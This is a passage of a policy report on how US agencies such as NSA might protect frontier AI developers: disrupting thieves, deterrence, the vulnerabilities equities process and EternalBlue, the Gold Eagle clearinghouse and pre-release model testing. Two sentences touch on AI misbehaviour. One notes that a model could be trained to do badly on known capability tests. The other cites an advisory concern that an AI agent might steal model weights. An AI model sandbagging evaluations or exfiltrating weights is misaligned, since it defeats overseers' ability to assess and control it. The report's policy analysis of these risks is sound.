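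There appears to be no public evidence that any government has carried out a military or intelligence operation to protect an AI developer. The operations mentioned in the White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) concerned online scammers, Iran's nuclear program and the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. The closest public example of a state acting against someone who stole from a frontier developer is the Ding case, which was a criminal case. Secret operations may exist, since governments have good reason to hide them and a developer might not know it had benefited. But there is no public record of success in this field from which to judge the value of combining security help for developers with the disruption of attackers.

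### What the March 2026 strategy changed

In the strategy it released on 6 March 2026, the White House promised to use the full range of offensive and defensive cyber operations and to defeat attackers before they breach American networks. It called intellectual property theft one of the greatest threats to global economies and promised to secure the "data, infrastructure, and models" behind American AI. Trump's officials also became more open about using cyber operations in military campaigns.

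The Trump administration's cyber strategy changed no laws. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) noted that each of the strategy's six main parts resembled earlier policy, and that it was unclear whether the administration would seek new legal powers or money for offensive operations. Before the release, DiMolfetta, in *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, reported plans to re-examine NSPM-13. That memorandum is classified, so the public might not learn of a change. Fattahi (2026), in *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, also criticized the resourcing, pointing out that the turn to offense came amid deep cuts to CISA.

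The strategy's bigger departure was its call for companies to help disrupt attackers. Trump acted on this call on 12 August in the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It sets up a program that lets vetted American companies, under federal control, break into foreign criminal groups' systems to spy on or damage them. American law normally treats such hacking as a crime, but it exempts authorized law enforcement and intelligence activity.

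An operation would go through these steps:

1. A company that has joined the program receives information about a threat, possibly from a victim that pays it.
2. It proposes an operation to the National Coordination Center, a federal body that runs the program.
3. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, coordinate and check for conflicts with other agencies.
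4. They approve the operation in writing, unless it is likely to kill or seriously injure someone or to amount to a use of force under international law.
5. The company carries it out and must stop if it hits an American target by mistake.

The program excludes groups that belong to a foreign government or operate wholly under its direction, which rules out the intelligence services most capable of stealing weights. But under the memorandum, officials are to assume that a group isn't part of the state unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A commercial hacking firm that does some work for a Chinese ministry might therefore qualify as a target, and so might a private company accused of stealing a model. Baker McKenzie's *United States president authorizes private sector cyber operations program* (2026) lists economic espionage among the crimes the program could cover.

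Private-sector cyber operations could give developers an alternative to asking an intelligence agency to respond. A developer could give its evidence to a security firm, which would run the operation instead of NSA or Cyber Command. But if a firm attacked what it thought was an ordinary criminal group, and the group was working for Chinese intelligence, Beijing could reasonably treat the attack as an American state operation. The program's announcement prompted warnings about escalation and wrong attribution (Coker, *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, 2026). Much depends on the program's operating procedures, which officials had to write by 11 October (Mondaq, *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Private-Sector Offensive Cyber Operations Against Transnational Criminal Organizations*, 2026).

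### Before, during and after a theft of weights

Disruption can achieve the most before a theft. Suppose an agency disables the servers a group has prepared, and the group needs two weeks to replace them. The operation may prevent the theft if the developer uses that time to close the security hole the group planned to use. If nobody warns the developer, the theft is probably only delayed. Disabling the servers and warning the developer are easier to coordinate within one agency.

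Delaying a thief also matters more for AI models than for many other secrets, because models become outdated quickly. A submarine design may stay valuable for decades, but a frontier model can fall behind its successors within a year, so a six-month delay could remove much of the value of stealing it.

Once copying has started, the developer can usually act faster than the state. It can cut its own connection in minutes, while an agency must wait for a judge or military commander to review its request. If the link can move 2 terabytes in 4.4 hours, the transfer would probably finish before the government approved an operation. If the link is capped so that the transfer takes 18.5 days, an agency has a real chance to disable the receiving server. But if the agency disables it on day 9 and the thief has already saved the first half elsewhere, the thief needs only 9.5 more days to copy the rest.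 The agency can help more by telling the developer where the data is going and whether the thief has a second way in.

Destroying one server doesn't recover a stolen model, because the thief can keep copies on several servers and on portable drives that no hacker can reach. If there are five copies and an operation has an independent 80 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of destroying all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. With ten copies, it is about 11 percent. The agency would also never know that it had found the last copy.

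The state can still make the stolen model less useful. It can restrict the thief's access to chips and cloud services, sanction companies that sell access to the model, and take down servers that hackers use to access it. Intelligence about who has the copy also helps potential victims prepare. But this work has to continue for as long as the weights are useful.

### How quickly disrupted groups return

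The best research on disrupting attackers concerns criminals who sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. These services are useful to study because researchers can count the attacks. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of attack data and found that taking down a single service reduced attacks only briefly. An FBI operation in December 2018 that made arrests and seized many sites cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

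A later study, *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025), found faster recovery after two waves of seizures that began in December 2022. More than half the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within one day, and all those seized in the second came back, typically within two days. The returning sites had lost 80 to 90 percent of their visitors. But total attacks fell for six weeks at most, and the second wave had little effect on them.

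Larger criminal groups have returned too. Emotet, a network that spread malware by email, was active again in November 2021, ten months after an international operation took it down. LockBit, a group that extorted money by locking victims' files, opened a new website within days of a police operation in February 2024. However, Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, estimated that LockBit's ransom income fell by about 79 percent in the second half of that year. The police had exposed LockBit's systems and some of its partners, which probably did more lasting damage than the loss of servers.

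These findings apply only partly to state hackers. A criminal service loses customers who no longer trust it, but an intelligence service has a budget, protection from arrest and orders to continue. In November 2024, after the FBI's first operation against the routers Volt Typhoon used, the security company SecurityScorecard reported that the group was rebuilding its network. Restarting a cleaned router also removed the FBI's protection against reinfection. The security company Zscaler reported that Mustang Panda had new tools within a few months of the PlugX removal.

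The operation against Flax Typhoon went better. Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, said the hackers tried to move their network to new servers and attacked the FBI's systems, but abandoned the network when the FBI found the new servers within hours. This is the FBI's own account, and the hackers may have kept spying by other means. Still, it suggests that pursuing a group after the first strike works better than a single takedown. Doing this for every group that targets AI developers would take many skilled people, and many of them could otherwise be helping developers fix security weaknesses.

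### Would thieves be deterred?

Supporters of disruption hope that it will also deter groups it doesn't hit. A government that expects to suffer for stealing a model may decide not to try. Sanctions, indictments and cyber operations could all help deter theft, even when they don't recover what was stolen.

The threatened punishment has to be large because it is uncertain. Suppose a stolen model is worth $1 billion to a foreign state. If the United States has a 40 percent chance of identifying the thief and a 50 percent chance of then responding, the state faces a 20 percent chance of punishment. The punishment would have to cost it more than $5 billion to outweigh the gain. Now suppose better security halves the chance that an attempted theft succeeds, and the United States also punishes failed attempts. The expected gain falls to $500 million, and any penalty above $2.5 billion would outweigh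 it. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a threat works better when the model is also hard to steal.

Some evidence suggests that China responds to pressure. In *Redline Drawn*, the security company FireEye (2016) found that successful intrusions by Chinese groups had dropped sharply since mid-2014. The United States indicted the five officers in May 2014, and Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2015 not to support hacking for commercial gain. But FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganization of the military, so the American measures may explain only part of the drop. By late 2018, a senior NSA official was saying publicly that China was breaking the agreement.

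Threats to punish ordinary espionage are less credible because the United States spies too. The 2015 agreement covered only theft for commercial advantage. China could say it copied a frontier model for military reasons, and American officials can hardly call that unacceptable while their own intelligence agencies have orders to collect foreign AI technology.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took deterrence much further in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that no major state would let a rival gain decisive power through AI. If one country came close, others would sabotage its project, first covertly, for example by hacking a training run, and if necessary by bombing data centers. Each government would hold back because it expected sabotage. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it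 already described relations between the great powers.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal concerns a race to build powerful AI more than the theft of existing models. It is still relevant to theft, because a state that can steal a rival's weights has more reason to let the rival's project finish instead of sabotaging it. They also wanted strong protection for weights, mainly to stop terrorists and other rogue actors from getting them.

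RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) challenged the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but a government may not know how close a rival's AI project is to a dangerous advance. It might sabotage an ordinary training run by mistake, or wait too long. The victim may be unable to tell sabotage from a technical fault, and if it recognizes an attack, it could blame the wrong country. A cyberattack may also delay a project by only a few weeks, which would tempt the attacker to use stronger means.

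*Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (Kreps and Schneider, 2019) offers some reassurance about escalation, at least for the milder operations. In its survey experiments, Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects. Leaders make these decisions, though, and they might react very differently from the public if they thought the attack had deprived them of a decisive lead. Bombing a data center would carry the same risk of starting a war as other conventional attacks.

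The proposal is also hard to reconcile with defensive assistance. Mutual deterrence requires each side to be able to sabotage the other's projects, but an agency that helps developers reach SL5 is trying to keep foreign intelligence services out altogether. If the agency succeeded, China would lose its covert options and would have to either accept an American lead or threaten something much more dangerous.

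## Deciding whether to fix or keep a software flaw

An agency that wants to read a foreign hacking group's server often needs to exploit a flaw in the server's software, and American AI developers may run the same software. The agency then must make an equities decision. It can report the flaw to the software's maker, who can fix it for everyone, or keep it secret for use against foreign targets and leave American users exposed.

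Suppose a popular open-source program for running AI models has a flaw, and three American developers and a Chinese competitor all use the program. Under NSPM-11, intelligence agencies must prioritize collecting foreign AI technology, and NSA could use the flaw to enter the Chinese company's network. But if Chinese intelligence found the same flaw, it could copy the American developers' model weights. Fixing only the American copies wouldn't work for long, because someone would probably notice the change and work out what it was for.

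The choice is easier for many flaws. If only one American developer uses the faulty code, NSA has no foreign target for the flaw and loses nothing by reporting it. The two jobs conflict most over software that both American developers and foreign targets use, such as the Linux operating system.

### Why agencies want to keep some flaws

Rob Joyce, who ran the NSA's hacking unit before becoming White House cybersecurity coordinator, argued that the government needs to keep some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). A careful foreign intelligence service may leave few other ways into its systems.

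Keeping a flaw secret can also help developers, because NSA may need the flaw to gather the intelligence it uses to warn them. If NSA reported every flaw immediately, developers would run safer software but might get fewer warnings.

Reporting a flaw also doesn't guarantee that users will install the fix, and rival states may not report the flaws they find. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the government within two days of discovering them, which may let Chinese hackers learn about them early.

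The agencies' case for keeping a flaw is weaker when they have another way into the target. Joyce himself told a security conference in January 2016 that there were easier, less risky and more productive ways into most networks than zero-days. Hackers can steal a password, for example, or use a known flaw that the owner never fixed. So the best reason to keep a flaw is that the agency can't reach an important target without it.

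The number of flaws NSA keeps is secret. In 2016 Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, estimated with "moderate confidence" that it had only dozens, not the hundreds he had expected, according to Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016). The agency also buys flaws, and EPIC's *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* cites a Washington Post report that it spent $25 million on them in 2013. Both figures predate AI models that can find flaws in large numbers.

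### How the American process works

American agencies decide whether to fix or keep a software flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* reports that the government had used flaws offensively since at least the 1990s but had no process for weighing them across agencies until 2010. In 2015 the government released a heavily redacted version of its rules. The Intercept's *Ex-White House Officials Criticize Vague Rules Around Disclosure of Hacking Tools* (2016) reported that two former White House officials thought the government was losing the public's trust by refusing to explain more.

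The White House published a much fuller charter on 15 November 2017. Under the charter, a decision goes through these steps:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw submits it if the flaw is newly discovered and not publicly known. The agency recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. NSA, which provides the secretariat, notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object. If they object, they have seven more to discuss it.
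4. If they still disagree, the Equities Review Board decides by consensus or, failing that, by a vote. It meets monthly, or sooner if necessary. An agency that loses can take the matter to the National Security Council.
5. If the board decides to disclose, the maker should hear within seven business days where possible. If it decides to keep the flaw, it must look again every year.

The board has representatives from ten departments and agencies: Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Central Intelligence Agency. NSA can't win a vote by itself, but it probably supplies many of the flaws and knows the most about their intelligence value, so other members rely heavily on its information. The Defense Department includes both NSA's spies and its defensive staff, and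 may settle disagreements between them before the board hears the case.

The board weighs four kinds of interest:

- **Defense:** how widely Americans use the product, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it, and whether users will install a fix.
- **Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations:** how useful the flaw is, and whether agencies have other ways to get the same result.
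- **Commerce:** what would happen to the government's relations with industry if its knowledge of the flaw came out.
- **International relations:** what would happen to relations with other countries.

Between silence and full disclosure, members have other options. They can limit how agencies use the flaw, warn allied governments in secret, or tell users how to protect themselves without explaining why. For example, NSA could advise AI developers to turn off a faulty feature. This would partly protect the developers and still let agencies use the flaw elsewhere, but other users would stay exposed, and an attacker who heard the advice would know where to look for the flaw.

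A flaw may be exempt from the process if the government has signed an agreement with a foreign or private partner that restricts disclosure. In 2016, before the charter, the FBI declined to submit the method it had bought to unlock a terrorist's iPhone, because it hadn't bought the technical details. A more welcome exception covers flaws found by security researchers or during incident response, if officials intend to disclose them quickly.

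The public learns little about the results of these decisions. NSA reported in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. A former White House official quoted by Lincoln Daily News thought it reasonable to assume that NSA had used many of these to gather intelligence before disclosing them. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Joyce also put the government's disclosure rate above 90 percent. Neither figure shows how long agencies waited to disclose flaws or how dangerous the remaining ones were.

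In December 2019 Congress required the Director of National Intelligence to report on the process every year and publish a few totals. The first public total showed that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, 10 of which they had reviewed in earlier years and presumably kept until then. It didn't show how many flaws they were still keeping.

The 2017 charter appears to have no published replacement, and CISA still cited it in September 2025. It is a presidential policy, so a president can change it without Congress, possibly in secret. A 2017 bill to put the process into law and have Homeland Security chair the board didn't pass. Michael Daniel, who oversaw the process as Barack Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argued in *After the Flood* (2026) that the coming flood of AI-discovered flaws demands changes to it.

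### EternalBlue

EternalBlue is the best-known example of what can go wrong when an agency keeps a flaw. It was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let an attacker take over a computer across a network without a password or any mistake by the user. Former officials told reporters that NSA had used it for more than five years and that it had been extremely productive.

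- **August 2016:** A group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools.
- **Early 2017:** NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw.
- **14 March 2017:** Microsoft released a fix.
- **14 April 2017:** The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.
- **12 May 2017:** WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded a ransom, used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The United States later blamed North Korea.
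- **27 June 2017:** NotPetya, a destructive program that the United States attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world.

WannaCry forced England's health service to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British government later put the cost to the service at £92 million. The White House estimated NotPetya's damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya also spread using stolen passwords, so EternalBlue wasn't responsible for all of that damage.

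The agencies can fairly point out that many WannaCry victims hadn't installed the fix Microsoft released 59 days before the attack, and that some would probably not have installed an earlier one either. But if NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, owners would have had years to install the fix, and many would have replaced their old computers in the meantime.

Another group may have had these tools before the Shadow Brokers did. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group, which others have linked to China, was using versions of related NSA tools by March 2016. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them after observing an NSA attack. An agency can therefore lose exclusive knowledge of a flaw through theft or by using it, even if nobody else discovers it independently.

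### A simple decision rule

The following rule is an illustration, and no agency is known to use it. Let V be the intelligence value of keeping a flaw, L the harm if someone else finds it, r the chance each year that someone does, and T the number of years the agency keeps it. The chance that nobody finds it in T years is (1 − r)^T, so the agency should keep the flaw only if:

V > (1 − (1 − r)^T) × L

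Suppose the flaw is worth $200 million to the agency over two years and would cause $500 million of harm if someone else found it.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery (r) | Chance over two years | Expected harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.12 | About $60 million | Keep |
| 20% | 0.36 | $180 million | Keep, narrowly |
| 60% | 0.84 | $420 million | Report |

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study of more than 200 zero-day exploits by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, estimated that outsiders would discover and publicly disclose about 5.7 percent of a typical stockpile within a year. The true rate of rediscovery was presumably higher, because a foreign intelligence service that finds a flaw won't announce it.

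Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated a higher rate in *Taking Stock* (2017). They studied more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, the Android phone system and encryption software, and found that 15 to 20 percent were discovered independently by at least two parties within a year. Many researchers were examining this popular software, so the estimate may overstate the risk of rediscovery for an obscure flaw that an intelligence agency has kept. Both studies also predate AI models that are good at finding flaws. The 60 percent rate is an assumption, used to show what would follow if AI made rediscovery much more common.

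The rule leaves out the risk that the tool is stolen. If the annual chance of theft is 5 percent, the probability in the 6 percent case becomes 1 − (0.94 × 0.95)², or about 0.20. That raises the expected harm to about $100 million, but keeping the flaw is still the better choice in this example. The rule also assumes that reporting the flaw prevents all the harm, and EternalBlue shows that this is too optimistic.

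A more serious difficulty, as with warnings, is that NSA would lose V while much of L falls on others. NSA can also estimate V better than anyone else, but L could be enormous and very hard to estimate for a flaw that exposes several developers' weights.

### What AI does to rediscovery

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. IBM's *Anthropic's most powerful AI raises the stakes for cybersecurity* reports that one of them, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Mythos can also analyze compiled code, the form in which companies ship most commercial software, so attackers can search for flaws in products whose source code they have never seen.

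*Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that testing of Mythos uncovered flaws in secret US government systems. *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that a project by the software security company Chainguard validated more than a dozen flaws in one open-source project during a six-hour Mythos run. Most of them let an attacker run code remotely without logging in. This is Chainguard's own claim, and the company benefits from interest in its service, but Anthropic's findings make the claim believable.

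These discoveries show that AI can find flaws people missed for decades, but not how often two searchers find the same flaw, which is what r measures. Suppose current methods can find 10,000 flaws in a program, and outsiders find 600 of them at random each year. The chance that they find a particular flaw in a given year is 6 percent. If AI lets them find 6,000 a year, the chance rises to 60 percent. But if AI also makes ten times as many flaws findable, the chance stays at 6 percent.

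But the search isn't random, so two teams that point the same model at the same program will probably find many of the same flaws. The government's effort to prevent duplicate scans and remove duplicate reports suggests that overlap is already a practical problem. For flaws in popular software, r has probably risen, though the public evidence doesn't support a particular number. An agency that is keeping a flaw could learn more by running several leading models on the affected software. If one of them finds the flaw cheaply, the agency should assume that a foreign service can too.

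A higher r also makes long delays more dangerous. When r is 60 percent a year, the chance that someone else finds the flaw within one month is only about 7 percent. Keeping the flaw briefly for an urgent operation could therefore make sense even when keeping it for two years would not. But the charter allows a full year between reviews, which now looks far too long for software that many people are scanning.

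The number of decisions could also overwhelm the board. If AI helped agencies find 5,000 flaws a year, and the agencies disagreed about a tenth of them, the board would have to decide on more than 40 at each monthly meeting. Disclosing flaws by default, and reviewing only those an agency asks to keep, would reduce that work.

AI also changes V, but the direction is less clear. An agency that can easily find replacements loses less by reporting any one flaw. But if software makers use the same models to fix nearly all flaws, the few that remain could become much more valuable, and agencies would have a stronger reason to keep them.

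### The clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the treasury secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The clearinghouse coordinates scanning, finds and validates flaws, and helps distribute fixes. Companies take part voluntarily. The treasury secretary must consult the National Cyber Director, CISA and NSA.

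The clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, launched on 14 July. The White House announcement (2026) named the Department of War as a partner but didn't mention NSA, which is part of that department. At launch, the administration hadn't specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The administration also didn't identify the participating companies, though Anthropic has said it will take part, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

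CISA said in August that the process depends heavily on VINCE, a flaw-reporting platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Anyone can report a flaw, even anonymously, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. Gold Eagle's software checks the report and looks for duplicates. If the report qualifies, CISA opens a case in VINCE to coordinate the fix and its publication, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

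The clearinghouse also looks for flaws itself. In The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior official said it would use models such as Mythos, and that engineers from government and industry would decide which flaws to fix first. It is unclear whether any of those engineers work for NSA.

Outside experts see some value in the clearinghouse but doubt its design. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, a longtime specialist in reporting flaws, praised the idea of turning a mass of AI reports into something defenders can use. But she warned that the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts, that Treasury lacked the trust and relationships the work requires, and that a central store of unfixed flaws was a "juicy target". Alex Stamos, a security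 executive, thought the government should rebuild CISA instead of creating something new.

Delay is especially dangerous because attackers are so fast. Cybersecurity Dive cited a March estimate by the security company Mandiant that exploits appeared an average of seven days before fixes. If reports wait in a queue for weeks, anyone with secret access to it, whether a foreign hacker or an American agency with foreign targets, has a list of working ways into American systems.

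NSA's advisory role creates a less obvious conflict of interest. If the clearinghouse decides who scans which software, NSA could advise it to direct others away from products with flaws that NSA is keeping secret. There is no evidence that it has done this, and such advice might reveal the flaws. But participants can't rule it out if they don't know who sets the scanning priorities.

### Could NSA use what a company reports?

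Under CISA's policy, *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the reports CISA collects are exempt from the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, so the agencies don't vote on whether to withhold those flaws. CISA works with the maker to fix them. If the maker doesn't respond, CISA may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to make contact. This is good protection against an agency keeping a flaw secret for years.

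Neither CISA's policy nor the June executive order bars NSA or Cyber Command from exploiting a reported flaw before users install the fix. CISA's policy also predates Gold Eagle, so it may not cover flaws that military or intelligence staff find for the clearinghouse. A confidential rule may exist, but a company deciding whether to share can't rely on one it hasn't seen.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 sets the clearest legal limit. It lists the permitted uses of information shared under it, including descriptions of security flaws. Ordinary foreign intelligence isn't on that list, though using a flaw to stop an attack might qualify.

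This protection covers only information shared under the Act, which may lapse again in December. A senior official told The Record that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act. Information that companies share before a lapse stays protected, but they would need another basis for protecting later reports. The law firm Wiley suggests in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that contract terms might provide one. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, warns that opponents in a lawsuit might subpoena what companies report.

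A flaw that NSA finds while helping a developer may have less protection against being kept secret. Suppose NSA's testers break into a developer's network through a zero-day in a commercial login product. The charter exempts flaws found during incident response that officials intend to disclose quickly, but a planned red-team exercise doesn't clearly fit. If the exemption didn't apply, NSA would have to submit the flaw to the equities process, where the board could vote to keep it secret. NSA might then know that the developer was vulnerable but be unable to tell it why.

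Developers can ask for better terms before they give NSA's testers access to their networks. An agreement could require NSA to tell the developer about every flaw it finds there, report flaws in outside products to their makers within a fixed time, and withhold the findings from its offensive staff until a fix is available. NSA would lose some opportunities, but it would have no access to the network without the developer's consent. A developer that expects NSA to keep the best discoveries for itself has good reason to hire commercial testers instead.

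NSA could still find the same flaw independently. Its offensive staff might have been using it for a year when a developer reports it, and requiring them to stop at once because of the report would be unreasonable. NSA may also get access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, which would make independent discoveries more likely. A workable separation rule would require offensive staff to record and date each flaw when they find it. An inspector could then check those records against the clearinghouse's reports to see whether NSA had the flaw first. But even if it did, the developer's report would show that someone else can find the flaw, so NSA should immediately reconsider whether to keep it instead of waiting for the annual review.

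## When the protector also tests, buys and regulates the models

NSA's early access to new models comes from section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Besides protecting developers and spying on foreign attackers, NSA now judges how dangerous American models are. The US government also buys these models and can restrict who uses them. A developer might want NSA's help against thieves but worry about what else it will have to give up.

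### How section 3 works

Trump gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days to design a process with the following steps, according to the text published by the White House:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA Director decides whether a particular model qualifies. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the CISA director and others, but doesn't need their agreement.
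3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

The final clause rules out reading section 3 as authority to require licensing or approval of new models. It doesn't stop the government from restricting a model under another law.

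Officials had considered stricter versions of the order. An early draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and a later one reportedly would have allowed 90 days of access. Under the final order, the government can't approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explained.

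A developer can decline the program but not the designation, as Christopher Koopman, who leads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The developer can't see or contest the benchmark, and the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate". Koopman's point applies best to released models, which NSA can test through an ordinary subscription. NSA can hardly score an unreleased model unless the developer shares it.

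Being chosen as a partner could be worth a lot of money to a security company, because early access lets it find and fix flaws before its competitors. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced it was expanding access to Mythos from roughly 50 organizations to 200. But Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* noted that the order has no criteria for choosing partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use this role against companies it is in conflict with, Tom's Hardware reported.

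### What has happened since August

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework, but it didn't release the document, the testing metrics or the start date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. On 13 October Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who may read it.

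The agencies have good reasons to keep the tests secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers might use the results to choose which models to steal. But neither reason explains why the public can't read the rules on who may use a model during the test and for what purpose.

The White House told major developers in August that the program excludes open-weight models. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, wants American open models to become a leading choice around the world, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), and a slow or secretive review could hinder that. But testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for others, because the developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. NSA may lose little by skipping open models if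 they stay well behind the closed ones it has tested, but the exclusion will look like a serious mistake if they catch up.

There is little public evidence about how much testing has taken place under the framework. On 16 October, NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology did jointly publish ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. One concern is that an agent might itself steal a model's weights. NSA took part through its AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center.

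### What "access" could mean

When Kosiba, the NSA deputy director, said on 27 August that the agency wanted access to all the models, he added that "we're going to take advantage of that". He didn't say whether NSA had received an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* listed several things he might have meant, which would give developers very different amounts of control:

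- **Use through the developer's own service.** The developer keeps the weights and can cut off access. It may also be able to see NSA's requests, depending on the contract.
- **A version inside a government network.** The developer may see almost nothing of how NSA uses it.
- **Access for testing the security of classified networks.** NSA would be examining its own defenses, though a model that can find weaknesses there can probably find them elsewhere.

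A developer may see little of how a government agency uses its model. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic has no direct view of how the Department of War uses Claude Gov, the company's version of Claude for national security work, and can't technically enforce its usage limits, which exist only in the contract.

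Testing a model's hacking ability can involve much the same work as spying with it. To find out whether a model can break into a system, testers give it real software and see whether it finds a flaw it can exploit. If it does, NSA learns both that the model is dangerous and how to exploit the software. The agency could report the flaw or submit it to the equities process, but its spies might want to use it.

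Defense One noted an August report in The New York Times that NSA was already experimenting with versions of Mythos. According to current and former officials, the agency was testing the defenses of American military networks and evaluating whether the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This may be entirely within the terms Anthropic agreed to, since as of January 2026 its usage policy for the department's suppliers permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

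NSA has a strong claim to early access to models. It knows better than most agencies what a model would need to do to threaten a well-defended network, and foreign intelligence services may soon have similar models. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He also wanted a role for the Commerce Department.

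The NSA Director's power to designate models as covered creates a conflict of interest, because NSA may get to use a designated model before almost anyone else. The director could have a reason to set the threshold low, or to prefer a full 30 days of access when a week would be enough for testing. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it is hard for outsiders to check because the threshold is secret.

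### Protections and missing terms

Section 3 requires "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and nondisclosure. It also requires protection against insiders and limits on use. The limits on use are probably the most important of these for a developer worried about espionage, but the public text doesn't say what they are. It leaves these questions open:

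- May NSA use the model in foreign operations during the test, or keep using it afterwards?
- Can staff who conduct those operations take part in the testing?
- If NSA receives a copy of the weights, when must it delete them?
- Who decides what happens to software flaws that the model finds?
- What can the developer do if an agency breaks the terms?

The order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, so the answers would have to be in a contract. The framework may contain good answers. A developer negotiating access can presumably ask to see them, though its customers can't.

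Testing can also make theft easier. If a developer sends its weights to NSA, they could be stolen from there too, and NSA's own secrets can leak, as EternalBlue did. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping the weights and letting testers use the model through a secure connection, although NSA might not want the company to see its most sensitive tests.

### The civilian alternative

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was testing models before the order. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have let it test their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. PYMNTS reported in *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026.

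As with red-team exercises, developers can more easily trust CAISI, which doesn't spy, while NSA can use secret intelligence in its tests. CAISI also belongs to a standards body that can publish advice for the whole industry. The best arrangement might be for CAISI to run most tests and ask NSA for help with a few.

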